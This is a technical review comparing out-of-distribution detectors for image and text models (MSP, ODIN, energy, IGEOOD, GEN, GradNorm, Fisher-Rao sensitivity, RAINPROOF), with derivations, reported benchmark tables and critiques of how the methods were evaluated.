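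|---|---|---|
| From held-out images | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| From training images | 0.277 | 0 |

With the held-out template, the OOD image looks more unusual than the in-distribution image. With the training template, the order reverses and the detector behaves like MSP. IGEOOD's centroids also come from training images, so they may have the same fault.

### IGEOOD with black-box access

IGEOOD replaces the averages with centroids fitted under the Fisher-Rao distance:

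1. For each class, take the training images with that label. Find the logits μ_k whose softmax output has the smallest average Fisher-Rao distance to the outputs for those images.
2. Divide the new input's logits by the temperature T and apply the softmax.
3. Add up the Fisher-Rao distances from this output to all the centroids.
4. Flag the input if the sum is at or below the threshold. A low sum is suspicious because outputs spread over many classes tend to have low sums.

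Gomes and colleagues fitted the centroids by gradient descent, passing over the training outputs 100 times. Each centroid started with a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Collecting the training outputs took 83 seconds on one graphics processor, and fitting the centroids took another 1.2 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 11 seconds for CIFAR-100.

Each centroid is a kind of median because it minimises the average distance rather than the average squared distance. With two classes, it is exactly the median. If five cat pictures give "cat" probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.990 and 0.100, the centroid is at 0.995, whereas the mean is 0.816. A few misclassified training images therefore hardly move the centroid. But for a confident classifier, the centroid also lies closer to the corner than the mean does.

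#### The networks and the images

The tests used two architectures, DenseNet-BC-100 and ResNet-34, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). Their classification accuracy was 94% to 95% on CIFAR-10, about 77% on CIFAR-100 and 95% to 97% on SVHN.

Gomes and colleagues tested each network on eight OOD datasets. Six were the same for every network: Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs of objects), LSUN and Places365 (scenes), Textures, Chars74K (letters and digits in natural scenes) and Gaussian noise. The other two were whichever of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN the network had not been trained on. They shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

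An automatic search set the temperature using a ninth OOD set, iSUN, which contains scenes. It tried 500 temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and kept the one with the highest TNR at 95% TPR. The same search set the temperatures for the energy score and for ODIN without its change to the input, which is MSP at a tuned temperature. Plain MSP used T = 1.

#### Most of the gain comes from temperature

The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR, in percent, averaged over the eight OOD sets.

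| Network and training data | MSP | ODIN, temperature only | Energy | IGEOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.5 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 41.7 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 76.2 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Average | 44.9 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |

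IGEOOD detected 6.7 percentage points more of the OOD images than MSP, but tuning MSP's temperature alone gained 5.4 of those points. The Fisher-Rao distances and centroids therefore added at most 1.3 points. IGEOOD led the energy score by 0.5 points, and more than half of that lead came from the DenseNet trained on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, every score missed about four in five OOD images.

The average AUROCs are even closer, at 84.8% for both MSP and ODIN, 85.2% for energy and 85.7% for IGEOOD. On both SVHN networks, MSP has the highest AUROC of the four methods.

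For five of the six networks, the search chose T = 1,000 for ODIN, the highest temperature allowed. At that temperature the softmax is almost linear, and its largest entry is approximately

1/C + (top logit − average logit) / (C T)

ODIN then ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average one, which is quite different from ranking them by ordinary confidence.

#### Retraining and the choice of tuning data

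Gomes and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 DenseNet five more times from different random starting points. The average TNRs were 41.7% for MSP, 59.7% for ODIN, 60.1% for energy and 60.6% for IGEOOD. The standard deviation between networks, averaged over the OOD sets, was 8 to 9 points for the last three scores.

All the scores used the same five networks, so a large spread between networks doesn't rule out a small but consistent advantage. IGEOOD's mean was higher than energy's on all eight OOD sets, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. ODIN's mean was higher than IGEOOD's on four of them, and ODIN had the highest average AUROC, 91.1% against 90.9%. Still, retraining the classifier should change the results much more than switching from energy to IGEOOD.

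The results also depend on the tuning data. Gomes and colleagues tuned the original CIFAR-10 DenseNet on each of the nine OOD sets in turn and tested it on the other eight. IGEOOD averaged 68.0% and energy 67.9%, and IGEOOD was ahead in five of the nine cases. IGEOOD's result ranged from 63.4% to 72.0%, but part of that range comes from the changing test sets, since MSP, which was not tuned, also varied between 49.4% and 55.4%.

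The published numbers are not precise enough for such small differences to be meaningful. Gomes and colleagues report 66.8% in one table and 64.3% in another for ODIN on this network, tuned on iSUN. This 2.5-point discrepancy is larger than the gaps between ODIN, energy and IGEOOD in the same setting, which are at most 1.5 points in either table.

#### Swapping the distance

Gomes and colleagues tested the choice of distance by replacing Fisher-Rao with KL. They also compared adding the distances with keeping only the smallest. These are the average TNRs for the DenseNet, in percent.

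| Training data | Fisher-Rao, sum | KL, sum | Fisher-Rao, smallest | KL, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| SVHN | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 62.3 |

When the detector adds the distances, Fisher-Rao and KL differ by at most 0.6 points. Fisher-Rao's score drops by 0.7 to 4.2 points when the detector keeps only the smallest distance. So in IGEOOD, how the detector combines the distances matters more than which distance it uses, and the geometry that motivates the method accounts for little of its performance. Any formula that is sensitive to small probabilities on many classes might perform about as well when the distances are added.

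The formula matters much more when the detector keeps only the smallest distance, but neither formula is consistently better. KL is 3.9 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points behind on SVHN.

Gomes and colleagues refitted the centroids with KL, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of changing the distance. If the output is the first argument of the divergence, the centroid that minimises average KL is the mean of the outputs. The last column is then close to KL matching with training templates and a tuned temperature.

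#### Running time

With ten classes, IGEOOD took 66 microseconds to score an image, and the DenseNet itself took 28 milliseconds. With a hundred classes, they took 171 microseconds and 19 milliseconds, so IGEOOD added less than 1% to the running time in both cases. The number of terms grew a hundredfold, but scoring took only 2.6 times as long, presumably because a graphics processor computes many terms at once. This also weakens the objection that KL matching takes too much computation, at least for moderate numbers of classes.

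### GEN

GEN needs neither templates nor centroids. It uses the sum introduced earlier, taken over the M largest probabilities:

G(p) = Σ p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

The score is −G(p), so a high score indicates an in-distribution input. Liu, Lochman and Zach used γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

#### Why it needs no reference

A generalised entropy is a concave function G of the class probabilities, and every such function has a divergence of its own, the Bregman divergence:

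D_G(p‖q) = G(q) − G(p) + Σ (p_k − q_k) g_k(q)

Here g_k(q) is the slope of G at q in the direction of class k. Let the reference be the uniform distribution u. If G treats all classes alike, every slope at u has the same value, g. The last term is then g Σ (p_k − u_k), which is zero because both distributions sum to 1. What remains is

D_G(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p)

Since G(u) is the same for every input, ranking inputs by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by distance from the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution is still an implicit reference, but the detector never has to estimate or store it.

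This derivation applies to the sum over all classes. The truncated sum that Liu, Lochman and Zach recommend is not a distance from uniform. With γ = 0.1 and M = 100, the uniform output over 1,000 classes has G = 50.1, while an output spread evenly over 100 of them has G = 63.0. GEN therefore scores the second output as more out-of-distribution, although the first output's distance from uniform is zero.

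#### Why it drops the smallest probabilities

A small γ makes G very sensitive to small entries. At γ = 0.1, an entry of 0.5 adds 0.87 to the sum, an entry of 0.01 adds 0.63, and an entry of one in a million still adds 0.25. If 900 classes each have a probability of one in a million, they add 226 in total, although together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability. Random variation in such entries could decide the ranking, but truncation removes most of them.

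In the supplement to *GEN* (2023), Liu, Lochman and Zach varied M, the number of top classes used in the score, from 2 to 1,000. Using more classes made detection worse for most classifiers; the exception was a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16). The pattern was similar for the energy score computed from only the largest logits. Truncation therefore helps that score too, and it may explain part of GEN's advantage over scores that use every class.

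#### Results on ImageNet

The main test used six pretrained ImageNet classifiers and four OOD sets. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs, Textures contains patterns, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and ImageNet-O contains natural images that are especially likely to mislead classifiers. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, averaged over the four sets.

| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Shannon entropy | KL matching | GEN |
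|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Swin | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| Average | 81.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.7 |

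GEN beat MSP on every classifier, by 4.2 points on average. Energy and the maximum logit, which use information that the softmax discards, beat GEN only on ViT-B/16. Liu, Lochman and Zach state that GEN improves the average AUROC by at least 3.5% over other detectors that need no training data. That figure excludes Shannon entropy, the detector most closely related to GEN, over which the gain was 2.6 points.

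KL matching was only 0.7 points behind GEN, and might have equalled or passed it with held-out templates. Liu, Lochman and Zach describe its templates as coming from training data, a choice that Lee and Kang found worsened the results. KL matching beat Shannon entropy on four of the six classifiers but did worse on Swin and ViT-B/16. The four wins fit the idea that templates add information about which classes share probability.

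The supplement also reports a test on two more OOD sets, SUN and Places, with M and γ unchanged. Average AUROC was 83.9% for GEN, 83.1% for MSP and 82.0% for KL matching. GEN's lead over MSP fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, and KL matching dropped below MSP. Both new sets contain scenes, so GEN's lead may have shrunk because of the type of image rather than because M and γ suited the original four sets.

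Temperature again affected MSP's AUROC, which on Swin was 78.0% at T = 0.2, 87.6% at T = 1 and 88.5% at T = 2. At T = 2, MSP was level with the maximum logit but still 3 points below GEN.

#### Is the output enough?

Liu, Lochman and Zach give practical and theoretical reasons for using only the output. Companies often deploy classifiers as black boxes and keep the training data confidential, so many users have no alternative. Common training losses also push the output towards a one-hot prediction. Inputs similar to the training data should therefore produce outputs very close to one-hot, and a sufficiently sensitive score can detect small departures from this. They also cite neural collapse, a hypothesis about trained networks which implies that the last hidden layer contains little information that the logits lack.

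The results support the argument about sensitivity, since GEN beat Shannon entropy on all six classifiers. They fit the argument from neural collapse less well, because Liu, Lochman and Zach raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 90.6% by combining GEN with a score from the hidden features. The gain was 11.6 points on BiT but only 1.0 on DeiT, so how much useful information is missing from the output depends heavily on the classifier.

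GEN had an average FPR95 of 54.5%, compared with 61.5% for MSP. This is a worthwhile improvement for a user who has only the outputs, but GEN still misses nearly all out-of-distribution inputs on some combinations of classifier and data. Its FPR95 was 97.3% on BiT with ImageNet-O, compared with 5.8% on ViT-B/16 with iNaturalist.

### What authors' own tests can establish

Tests by a method's inventors can show that it works under the conditions they describe. Comparisons on the same networks and images can also show how the method's parts affect its results, as IGEOOD's comparison of sums and smallest distances did. Results that go against the inventors' interest are especially trustworthy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended a simpler score over KL matching, and Gomes and colleagues published the retraining results that make IGEOOD's lead over energy look small.

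Such tests are much weaker evidence about which detector is best, because the authors choose the baselines, the OOD sets and the tuning data. IGEOOD's tuning images were scenes, and two of its eight test sets also consisted of scenes. On Textures, IGEOOD's average AUROC across the five retrained networks was 82.1%, below MSP's 87.2%. Methods that perform worse than their baselines are also less likely to be published, so published margins probably overstate the typical gain.

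Results from people promoting a different method avoid some of these problems. Liu, Lochman and Zach, who had no reason to favour KL matching, found that it beat MSP by an average of 3.5 points on their main ImageNet test, which is better evidence for it than its inventors' own results.

Authors can also deliberately give competing detectors an advantage. Lee and Kang tuned four of them, including GEN, on the same test sets they used for the comparison. If a new detector still does better, it has outperformed the others at close to their best performance.

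## Experiments using gradients or hidden layers

Gomes and colleagues tested IGEOOD at all three levels of access on the same six networks. Its average TNR at 95% TPR rose from 51.6% with outputs alone to 54.9% with gradients and 79.5% with hidden layers.

### Input perturbation and ODIN

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2018, slightly alters each input before scoring it:

1. Run the classifier on the input x and compute the score s(x), which in ODIN is the logarithm of the largest softmax probability at temperature T.
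2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to every pixel value.
3. Add a small amount ε to each pixel value whose gradient is positive, and subtract ε where the gradient is negative.
4. Run the classifier on the altered input and use the new score for detection.

Every pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, so for a small ε the total increase is approximately

s(x̃) − s(x) ≈ ε Σ |∂s/∂x_i|

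where x̃ is the altered input and the sum covers all pixel values. The perturbation therefore adds a new quantity to the score, the total size of the gradient.

At a very high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. Suppose this gap is 8 for both an in-distribution image and an OOD image, so the two tie. If the absolute gradients of the gap with respect to the input sum to 2,000 for the in-distribution image and 500 for the OOD image, a step of ε = 0.001 raises the gaps to about 10 and 8.5, and a threshold can then separate the images.

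The method helps only if in-distribution inputs usually have larger gradients. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that the perturbation tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution inputs. A plausible reason is that training makes the network respond strongly to features of its own classes. Slightly sharpening the fur in a cat picture may then raise the "cat" logit a lot, while an image without such features has less to sharpen. This tendency is empirical, and ODIN's definition doesn't guarantee it.

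A later method, PRO, instead perturbs inputs to lower the classifier's confidence, and Stoica and colleagues say that OOD inputs lose more confidence. For a very small step, reversing the direction changes the score by the same amount with the opposite sign, so an input that gains more from ODIN's step should also lose more from the reverse step. The observations from ODIN and PRO may both be true, because PRO takes several steps and the curvature of the score can matter, but they do not support one simple rule about which inputs are more sensitive.

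Stoica and colleagues also measured sensitivity without gradients. They added random noise to each input many times and recorded how much its GEN score varied. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on six OOD datasets, this variation alone detected OOD inputs with an average AUROC of 70.5%, which is better than chance but below the 83.7% for the median of the noisy scores.

### IGEOOD with grey-box access

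For the grey-box version of IGEOOD, Gomes and colleagues apply the same kind of step to the sum of Fisher-Rao distances. An input with a high sum counts as normal, so the step again makes each input look more normal. They tried 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.002 and chose the one that worked best on iSUN, as they did for the temperature. The table gives the average TNR at 95% TPR, in percent.

| Score | Outputs alone | With input perturbation | Gain |
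|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 50.3 | 55.8 | 5.5 |
| Energy | 51.1 | 54.4 | 3.3 |
| IGEOOD | 51.6 | 54.9 | 3.3 |

Perturbation improved every score by more than the largest difference between scores in either column. ODIN gained the most and overtook IGEOOD, so the small advantage that the Fisher-Rao distance had with outputs alone disappeared once all three methods could use gradients.

Perturbing an input requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass to compute the new score. Perturbation also does not improve detection on every dataset. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, ran ODIN on an ImageNet classifier, found that perturbation gave no further improvement, and set ε to zero.

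### GradNorm

GradNorm, a detector by Huang and colleagues, leaves the input unchanged and computes the gradient of KL(u‖p) with respect to the network's weights, where u is the uniform distribution and p is the network's output. The size of this gradient is the score, and a large gradient indicates an in-distribution input.

#### The last-layer gradient

The best version uses only the weights of the last layer, for which the gradient has a simple form. Let h be the vector of features that enters the last layer, and let W_ic be the weight from feature i to class c. The logit of class c is

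z_c = Σ_i W_ic h_i + b_c

where b_c is a constant. In terms of the logits at T = 1, the divergence is

KL(u‖p) = ln Σ exp(z_c) − (1/C) Σ z_c − ln C

Its derivative with respect to z_c is p_c − 1/C, and the derivative of z_c with respect to W_ic is h_i. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is (p_c − 1/C) h_i. All these entries together form the matrix (p − u)hᵀ. GradNorm adds up their absolute values, a sum known as the L1 norm:

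GradNorm = Σ_i |h_i| · Σ_c |p_c − 1/C| = 2 ‖h‖₁ TV(p, u)

The GradNorm score is the feature norm multiplied by twice the total variation distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. GradNorm uses the gradient of a KL divergence, but the distance in its score is total variation. When only one softmax output entry is above 1/C, this distance equals MSP − 1/C, so GradNorm is almost MSP multiplied by the feature norm.

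For example, the absolute differences between the output (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the uniform distribution sum to 1.205. With features (3, 1, 0), the score is 4 × 1.205 = 4.82. If the features are half as large and the output is the same, the score is 2.41. Any score based on the output alone would be the same for both inputs.

The formula also shows that GradNorm needs no backward pass. A user can compute the score directly from h and p, but reading h requires white-box access.

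#### What the feature norm adds

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, with plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures as the OOD data. They also tested the two factors separately. The table gives averages in percent.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| ODIN | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 71.0 |
| Feature norm alone | 74.7 | 71.0 |
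| Distance from uniform alone | 81.7 | 73.2 |
| GradNorm | 86.3 | 54.7 |

The distance from uniform performed about as well as the other output scores. The feature norm was a poor detector by itself, but multiplying the distance by it reduced FPR95 by 18.5 points, so the two apparently misclassify different inputs.

GradNorm also did much better than the KL value used directly as a score. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients are more informative than outputs, but the comparison changes two things at once. GradNorm adds the feature norm, and it also replaces KL(u‖p) with total variation, which is much less sensitive to tiny probabilities. Testing the factors separately gives clearer evidence, and it indicates that the gain comes from the features.

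Changing the temperature tests the formula. At T = 0.0625, almost every output is close to one-hot, so the distance from uniform is nearly constant and only the feature norm can affect the ranking. The AUROC was 74.7%, the same as for the feature norm alone.

#### Where GradNorm does less well

Using the L2 norm, which squares the entries before adding them, reduced the average AUROC from 86.3% to 79.0%. Using the gradients of all the network's weights reduced it to 81.1%. Huang and colleagues made these comparisons on the same four OOD datasets as the main test. If the comparisons guided their choice of the default version, the main result is somewhat optimistic.

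On a second ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm had an FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for energy, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 88.1% and 87.3%. GradNorm's AUROC was lower on larger versions of the first network, falling from 84.6% on the ordinary ResNetv2-101 to 78.9% on one three times as wide.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GradNorm had the best average results but did poorly on some scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and Places365 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 90.8% for ODIN and 86.0% for MSP. Its average lead came mainly from very good results on house numbers and cropped scenes.

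### Fisher-Rao sensitivity

The Fisher-Rao metric can also measure how much an output would move if the network's weights changed slightly. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) find that this sensitivity is greater for OOD inputs. This may be because training settles the weights where small changes have little effect on predictions for familiar inputs, but doesn't do the same for unfamiliar ones.

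#### Deriving the trace

If δ is a small change in the weights, the squared Fisher-Rao distance between the old and new outputs for a given input is approximately δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the weights for that input. The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the average effect over all directions of weight change. If every weight receives independent noise with variance s², the expected squared distance is approximately s² times the trace.

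For the weights of the last layer, the trace can be worked out by hand. The gradient of ln p_y with respect to those weights is the matrix h(e_y − p)ᵀ, where e_y is the one-hot distribution for class y. Its squared length is

‖h‖² ‖e_y − p‖² = ‖h‖² (1 − 2p_y + Σ p_k²)

The trace is the average of this expression when y follows the output distribution p. The average of p_y is Σ p_k², so

trace = ‖h‖² (1 − 2Σ p_k² + Σ p_k²) = ‖h‖² (1 − Σ p_k²)

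The second factor is the DOCTOR score, so sensitivity is feature size multiplied by uncertainty, and a high value signals an OOD input.

#### The problem with multiplying

The two factors can offset each other. In the GradNorm experiment, larger features indicated in-distribution inputs, but here they count as evidence that an input is OOD. Suppose an in-distribution image has ‖h‖² = 900 and the output (0.99, 0.01), while an OOD image has ‖h‖² = 100 and the output (0.90, 0.10). Their traces are nearly equal, at 17.8 and 18.0, even though either factor alone would separate the images easily.

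GradNorm avoids this problem because both of its factors are usually larger for in-distribution inputs. A similar conflict does arise if GradNorm uses the predicted class as its target instead of the uniform distribution. The gradient's L1 norm is then 2‖h‖₁(1 − p_max), and Huang and colleagues found that this version was much worse at detecting OOD inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues object to the product for a related reason. According to a summary of *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* on the website Paper Notes, they argue that one weak factor can suppress a strong one. Their final score therefore adds three terms:

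- uncertainty in the output, measured along the directions in which in-distribution outputs vary most;
- the squared length of the part of h that lies in the directions that best separate the known classes;
- the squared length of the rest of h.

They choose the sizes of the weights so that all three terms have the same variance on in-distribution data, which requires no OOD examples. They justify adding the terms by treating them as coming from separate spaces, where squared lengths add as in Pythagoras's theorem. This shows that a sum is consistent with the geometry, but not that these three terms are the right ones to add.

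The summary gives the following AUROCs, in percent, for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. ViM is an earlier detector that adds a score from the logits to a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual directions.

| Score | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | Places365 | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 91.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| IGEOOD | 91.7 | 97.9 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
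| ViM | 92.3 | 98.9 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| Sensitivity, original product | 89.0 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Sensitivity, product in selected directions | 90.1 | 97.3 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| Sensitivity, sum | 92.6 | 98.8 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 |

The original product did worse than the energy score on all four datasets, even though it also uses the features. Replacing it with the sum raised the average by 3.4 points, to about the level of ViM. Addition may not account for all of that gain, because the sum also has a third term that the products did not treat as a separate signal. The derivation is more useful for explaining existing scores than for improving accuracy.

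### KL divergence under sampled parameters

Instead of calculating sensitivity from a formula, a detector can change the weights and observe what happens. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, developed such a method mainly to find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. They adapted it to OOD detection as follows:

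1. Start from the trained weights and take 2,000 small random steps. Each step also follows the gradient that lowers the training loss, and a pull towards the original weights keeps the network close to where it started.
2. After each step, compute the KL divergence from the original output to the new output, with the original output first. Do this for the test input and for 1,000 in-distribution images.
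3. For each input, store the 2,000 KL values as a sequence.
4. Compare the test input's sequence with those of the in-distribution images, and flag the input if they agree poorly.

The method compares the classifier's output with its own earlier output for the same input, so it needs no class template. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, so its size is closely related to Fisher-Rao sensitivity. But the final score depends on both the size of the divergence and how it rises and falls as the weights change. Two inputs can have the same overall sensitivity but respond to different weights.

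Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested two ways of comparing the sequences. The online version handles each test input separately, using a correlation coefficient that is lower when two sequences differ in average size or variability, even if they rise and fall together. The offline version takes all the test inputs at once, arranges them on a map according to their correlations, and measures how far each lies from the in-distribution images. The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD, in percent. KNN measures the distance to the nearest stored features.

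| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Sampled KL, online | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Sampled KL, offline | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |

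The online version did worse than MSP in three of the four columns. The offline version had the best far-OOD results, but it did worse than MSP on near-OOD data. It had an advantage over the other detectors because it processes all the test inputs together, which can reveal groups of similar OOD inputs. A system that must decide on each input as it arrives cannot use the offline version.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since it runs every test input through the network after every step. In the backdoor experiments, 2,000 steps took about 0.12 seconds per image for a small ResNet-18 on an H100 graphics processor. This much compute is hard to justify when MSP needs only one forward pass and usually does slightly better than the online version.

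### IGEOOD with white-box access

The white-box version of IGEOOD applies the Fisher-Rao distance to hidden features instead of class probabilities. Gomes and colleagues take the output of the first convolutional layer and of each main block of the network, and average each feature over all positions in the image. For the DenseNet, this gives 624 numbers per input, compared with 10 or 100 logits.

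At each layer, they model the features of each class as a Gaussian. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the features as uncorrelated. A full covariance matrix would include correlations, but its estimates were numerically unstable. Tests on a DenseNet suggested that individual features were close to Gaussian in the earlier layers and less so in the last block.

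A single test input has no spread, so the method represents it as a Gaussian centred on its features, with the same standard deviations as the classes. The layer's score is the distance from this Gaussian to the nearest class. Summing the distances to all the classes did not help at this stage, although it did in the version that uses softmax outputs.

#### The Fisher-Rao distance between Gaussians

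For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared length of a small step under the Fisher information metric is

ds² = dμ²/σ² + 2 dσ²/σ²

A shift in the mean is shorter when σ is large, because wide distributions overlap more. The length of the shortest path between two such Gaussians is

ρ = √2 arccosh( 1 + [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 2(σ₁ − σ₂)²] / (4σ₁σ₂) )

For several uncorrelated features, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared ρ values.

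If the standard deviation stays fixed along the whole path, the second term of ds² is zero and the length is |μ₁ − μ₂|/σ. Combining the features then gives exactly the Mahalanobis distance. Gomes and colleagues cite this result for any fixed covariance matrix. If the standard deviations are equal only at the two ends, the distance can be shorter, because the path can widen the Gaussian first, move the mean while a given change in it adds less length, and then narrow the Gaussian again. The table shows this effect for one feature with the same standard deviation at both ends.

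| Gap between means, in standard deviations | Mahalanobis | Fisher-Rao |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.59 |
| 100 | 100 | 12.05 |

The Mahalanobis and Fisher-Rao distances nearly agree for small gaps, but Fisher-Rao grows much more slowly for large ones, so it gives less weight to a single extreme feature. For example, suppose one input differs from the class mean by 10 standard deviations on one feature, and another differs by 3 standard deviations on each of ten features. The first input is farther from the mean in Mahalanobis distance (10 versus 9.5) but closer in Fisher-Rao distance (5.6 versus 8.3).

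#### Combining and tuning the layers

A logistic regression combines the scores from the layers with IGEOOD's output score. It learns the weight of each score from examples of normal and abnormal inputs. Gomes and colleagues tried two sources of abnormal examples. One was adversarial images, which they made by altering in-distribution images to increase the classifier's loss. The other was 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they then tested on.

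When real OOD images were available, they also used a modified detector, IGEOOD+, which estimates the mean and standard deviations of the OOD features at each layer and adds the distance to that OOD distribution as another score. They compared both versions with the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), which also combines several layers. All the detectors used input perturbation. The table gives the average TNR at 95% TPR, in percent.

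| Data for tuning | Mahalanobis | IGEOOD or IGEOOD+ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 77.0 | 79.5 (IGEOOD) |
| 1,000 images from the test OOD dataset | 81.1 | 92.9 (IGEOOD+) |

#### Gain from access and gain from OOD samples

The benefit of hidden layers is clearest without OOD images. IGEOOD reached 79.5% after tuning on adversarial images, 24.6 points above its grey-box result. The tuning data differ between these experiments, so the gain is approximate, but it is far larger than any difference between output scores on these networks.

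Little of that gain is due to the Fisher-Rao distance, since Mahalanobis reached 77.0% with the same access. IGEOOD was ahead on only three of the six networks. Its average lead of 2.5 points came from the two CIFAR-100 networks, where it led by 10.5 and 7.7 points. On the other four, it was behind by an average of 0.9 points. The detectors also differ in more than the distance, since IGEOOD includes an output score and ignores correlations between features, while the Mahalanobis detector uses a full covariance matrix.

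The much higher result of 92.9% is due to the use of OOD samples. Using them only for tuning raised the Mahalanobis result by 4.1 points. IGEOOD+ was 13.4 points above IGEOOD, but it used the samples both for tuning and to learn where the OOD features lie. Its lead of 11.8 points over Mahalanobis is therefore little evidence of which distance is better, because only IGEOOD+ had a model of the OOD data. Also, few users have 1,000 examples of exactly the inputs they need to detect.

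The large gain from hidden layers may also not extend to other data. Gomes and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 92.8% for the Mahalanobis detector after tuning it on adversarial images. Huang and colleagues also tuned it on adversarial images for ImageNet, but measured only 62.0% on ResNetv2-101 and 46.8% on DenseNet-121. MSP, which uses only the network's output, did much better on both networks.

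Huang and colleagues suggest that Gaussian models of the classes become less reliable when there are a thousand classes. The type of image may also matter, since Gomes and colleagues shrank larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave patterns that early layers can detect regardless of what the picture shows. Even on their own data, white-box access made some kinds of OOD input easy to catch and left others difficult. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, the standard deviation of IGEOOD's TNR across OOD datasets was 33 to 35 points.

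## Experiments on text generators and text classifiers

A text classifier gives one softmax output per text, so every distance in the earlier sections applies to it unchanged. Text classifiers often have very few labels, though, which limits the information in each output. With two labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews, MSP, entropy and all the distances to the uniform distribution rank texts identically, because the top probability determines the other one.

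A text generator writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a softmax output over its whole vocabulary and picks the next token, so each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. A 30-token translation produces 30 softmax outputs, which a detector must combine into one score.

An early error also becomes part of the input to every later step, as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. A model they trained to summarise BBC articles wrote only "All images are copyrighted" for some CNN articles.

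### Averaging distances to the uniform distribution

RAINPROOF, the detector by Darrin and colleagues, has a version that needs no stored data:

1. Generate the text and keep the softmax output of every step.
2. Compute the Rényi divergence or Fisher-Rao distance from each output to the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.
3. Average these values over the steps and compare the average with a threshold.

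Darrin and colleagues also tried the minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the steps when they adapted older scores such as MSP to text, but the results were not useful.

The order α of the Rényi divergence matters much more for text than for images, because a vocabulary has many improbable tokens. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) says that orders above 1 emphasize likely tokens and orders below 1 emphasize improbable ones. For example, two outputs over 50,000 tokens might both give the top token a probability of 0.99, but one puts the remaining 0.01 on a single token and the other spreads it evenly over the rest. An order below 1 gives more weight to this difference than an order above 1 does.

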